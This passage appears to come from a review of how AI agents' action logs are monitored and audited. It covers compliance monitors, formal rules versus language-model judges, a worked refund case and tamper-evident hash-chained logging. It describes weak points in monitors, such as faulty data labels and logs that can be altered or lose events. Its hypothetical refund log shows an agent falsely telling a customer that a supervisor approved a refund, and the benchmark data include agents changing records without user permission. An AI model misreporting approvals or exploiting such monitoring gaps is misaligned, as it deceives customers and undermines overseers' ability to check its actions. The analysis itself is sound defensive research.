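Adding an approval field would not have helped AgentDojo. Each run contains exactly one user message, which sets the task, so the user has no chance to approve anything the agent later proposes. STAC runs average 2.61 user messages, but only 3 of the 483 runs contain words of permission before the harmful step.

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench, by contrast, has a policy that requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing any data. Of its 1,980 recorded runs, 88.7% contain a change. The user gives permission beforehand in 1,039 runs, which is 52.5% of all runs and about 59% of those with a change. In the remaining runs with a change, either the agent went ahead without permission or the search missed the user's wording. The benchmark has no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how well the five rules would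 detect them.

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event in future logs:

| Fields | What they can help establish |
|---|---|
| tool, action, object, recipient | what the agent did, and to what or whom |
| actor, session identifier | who acted, and in which session |
| approval identifier | which approval covers the action |
| timestamp | whether the agent met a time limit |
| state before, state after | whether the action took effect |
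| source, trust domain | where information came from, and whether to rely on it |

The last two fields are included because anyone who can influence what a log contains may be able to mislead a monitor that trusts it. But the list has no sequence number, so a lost approval may leave no visible gap.

### Monitors that check compliance during a run

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) monitors conversations for compliance with four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The agent must get consent before certain uses of data, use data only for declared purposes, include only necessary data in a tool call, and not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for it to be erased.

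The C-Trace monitor records messages from the user and the agent, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasure requests. Only the application's own consent mechanism can create a consent event, so a user's claim to have agreed earlier has no effect. C-Trace blocks actions that break a rule. It keeps one trace of the events it allowed and another of everything it observed, so an auditor can distinguish blocked attempts from actions that went ahead.

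The tests used four agents, for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank, all built on gpt-4o-mini and set up not to refuse requests. Each faced 400 attack dialogues. Microsoft's Presidio, which looks for personal data in one message or call at a time, missed most of the consent violations because they depend on what happened earlier. C-Trace let no violation through and raised no false alarms when the data labels were exact. This result follows largely from the design, since the check that counted successful attacks applied much the same definitions to the same events.

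The results with faulty labels are more informative. Kahani and colleagues randomly removed data categories, such as "email address", from the monitor's input and, in a separate test, added wrong ones. The table gives the worst result for any agent and type of attack.

| Error rate | Violations missed, categories removed | False alarms, categories added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
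| 50% | 60% | 54% |

Removing a category leaves no sign of the loss, because the monitor then treats the message as containing no such data. The researchers suggest blocking actions when the category is unclear and the data could be sensitive, which reduces missed violations but causes more false alarms.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, calculate a score instead of a single verdict. Each rule has a weight, and

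score = 1 − (total weight of violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

A monitor can use the same rules to score a finished log or to check a call before the agent makes it, but it has to wait until the run ends to judge rules that require something to happen eventually.

In a test of seven models on 12 kinds of workflow with simple arithmetic tools, every model was weakest at calling the tools in the right order, with pass rates between 11% and 69%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order, so correct answers are poor evidence that an agent followed a procedure.

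When the program blocked a violating call and warned the agent but let it repeat the call, scores rose for five models and fell slightly for two. Ending the run after repeated violations gave three of the seven models their lowest scores, because they could no longer recover. Stopping a real agent halfway through a transaction could also leave accounts or files in an inconsistent state.

The compliance score can also serve as a training signal. After training with it, a small model's average score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. But half of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to a model solution, so the gain is not due to the compliance score alone.

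### Formal monitors and language-model judges

Writing rules in logic takes expertise, which users can avoid by giving a language model the whole log and asking whether the agent broke a rule written in plain English. In the tests described earlier, Alamdari and colleagues found that such judges did worse than a formal monitor paired with a model that only labels the steps. To find out why, they generated artificial logs in which events were trivial to recognize. Each step described something like a red oval beside a deer, and the judge had to decide whether one event eventually followed another.

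The most capable models handled this simple rule even when the events were up to 1,000 steps apart. With a more complex rule, they too lost accuracy as the distance between events grew, as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, or as each step described more objects. Describing the rule in a different format did not reliably help.

The comparison has limits. In the tests on agents' logs, the judges received the rules in English, but the right answers came from the LTL versions, so any difference in meaning counted against the judges. The judges also had no tools. A model that can write and run code could build a small monitor for the rule, and the researchers list such programs as future work. The study's models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and newer models may do better.

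Agreement between a formal check and a judge can also be less reassuring than it looks. Elkoussy and Perez asked models questions about software and checked whether every name, path and number in an answer had appeared in a tool's output. This rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and a language-model judge accepted 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of the answers, only slightly more than the 75% or so expected from independent checks with the same acceptance rates.

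The figures also imply that only about 2.5% of answers passed both the rule and the judge, which is less than half of those the judge accepted. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the judge treats the rule as a minimum requirement. The rule also has a weakness, since it accepts any refusal that contains nothing to check.

### A log with a missing approval

Neither a judge nor a formal monitor can recover an event from a log that does not determine it. Suppose a company requires a supervisor's approval before an agent refunds more than $500. Approvals enter the log as separate events, and the logger numbers every event from the start of the case. One log contains the following:

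| Number | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | A customer requests a refund of $800 for order 71 |
| 2 | 10:01 | The agent looks up the order, and the tool confirms the amount |
| 3 | 10:02 | The agent tells the customer that a supervisor has approved the refund |
| 5 | 10:05 | The agent calls the refund tool |
| 6 | 10:05 | The tool reports that it has paid $800 |

A monitor that ignores the numbers finds no approval and reports a violation. That verdict is not trustworthy if the log can lose approvals.

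If the recorded entries are correct, the refund took place and needed approval. Event 4 is the only event missing before the refund, and only it can have been the approval, because the agent's message is not one. A monitor that tracks possible states has only "not approved" before event 4 and both "approved" and "not approved" after it. The refund complies with the rule only if it was approved, so the verdict is unknown.

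If the company also forbids agents to claim an approval before they have it, the same log proves that the agent broke that rule, whatever event 4 was. The log is complete up to the point where the agent told the customer about the approval, and it contains no approval before then.

Further evidence could settle the first rule:

| New evidence | Verdict on the refund |
|---|---|
| Event 4 turns up and is the supervisor's approval for order 71 | compliant |
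| Event 4 turns up and is a second look-up of the order | violation |
| The supervisor's system has an approval dated 10 seconds before the refund, but its clock may be 30 seconds off | unknown |
| The refund call also contains that approval's identifier, which the system creates only on approval | compliant |
| The supervisor's system has a complete register, with no approval for order 71 | violation |

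The agent could not have used the identifier before it existed, so the approval happened first, whatever the clocks show. Under the open-world reading, an empty register is evidence only if the auditor knows it is complete.

Statistics from other runs would not establish whether this refund was approved. If 95% of similar refunds were approved, the auditor might estimate a 95% chance that this one was too, but even that estimate is unreliable if the log loses some kinds of event more often than others.

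### What tamper-evident logging adds

An auditor may also suspect that somebody removed event 4. *Proof of Execution* (2026), by Rhodes and Kang of the company AlphaBitCore, describes a log designed to reveal such changes. The recorder signs every record and includes in it a hash of the previous record, which is a short code calculated from that record's contents. Changing a record changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next record. Deleting a record from the middle of the log or swapping two records also causes a mismatch.

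In the refund log, if the hash in record 5 matches record 3, event 4 never entered the chain. If it doesn't, there was another record in between, and the hash can be used to check whether a copy found later is genuine.

The prototype rejected every altered log in 10,000 trials. In another 10,000, it rejected every log in which an action had bypassed the required permission check. Rhodes and Kang note that these results confirm that the mechanism works but do not show that the system is secure against an attacker who can forge signatures. The overhead was about 2.7 milliseconds per run on one computer, which added 66% to the time of a very short task but 4% to a batch of 50 parallel ones.

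An unbroken chain protects the events in the log but does not show that every event was recorded. If a payment bypasses the recorder, the remaining records still form an unbroken chain. Signatures and hashes therefore cannot guarantee completeness, so the paper treats it as a separate assumption about how the company sets up the system.

The design supports that assumption by giving only one component the credentials to change data or make payments. This component must log each action and receive a signed confirmation before carrying it out. Every change within the system then has a record, unless the credentials leak or someone compromises the recorder. A recorded action may not have happened, however, because the component could crash after logging a payment and before making it.

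This discipline covers refunds but not approvals that a supervisor gives by telephone, so the log could contain every refund and still lack some approvals. A missing approval would therefore not prove a violation. To close that gap, the payment component would have to refuse any refund without a recorded approval for that order. Rhodes and Kang's design already requires every action to refer to a signed permission in the log, but an automatic policy check issues that permission, so the company would still have to make the supervisor's approval a condition of the check.
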